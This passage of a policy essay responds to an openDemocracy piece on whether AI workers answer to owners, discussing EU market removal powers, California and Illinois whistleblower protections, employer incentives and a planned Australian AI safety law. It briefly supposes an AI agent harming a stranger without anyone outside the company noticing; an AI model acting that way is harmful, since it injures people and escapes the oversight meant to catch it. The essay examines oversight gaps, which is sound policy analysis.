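openDemocracy's *Frontier Politics* makes the case that AI staff answer to owners. It argues that technologists are shaping the future on behalf of private companies that are free from democratic oversight. This was already an exaggeration by late 2026, since the European Commission could order a model off the market. The essay is also only partly right that contracts bind former employees to silence, because California and Illinois now forbid contracts that stop protected staff from reporting dangers to the authorities.

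Its main point holds better for individuals than for companies. Regulators and customers can penalize a company, but only Leila's employer can both see all her work and dismiss her. It will use that power mainly when her mistakes threaten its own interests. Those interests often match the public's, but they are least likely to when an agent harms a stranger and nobody outside the company notices.

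The Australian government hopes to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. To cover a case like Medicare, the law would have to require companies to report break-ins that injure nobody. The laws in New York and Illinois mostly do not require this.
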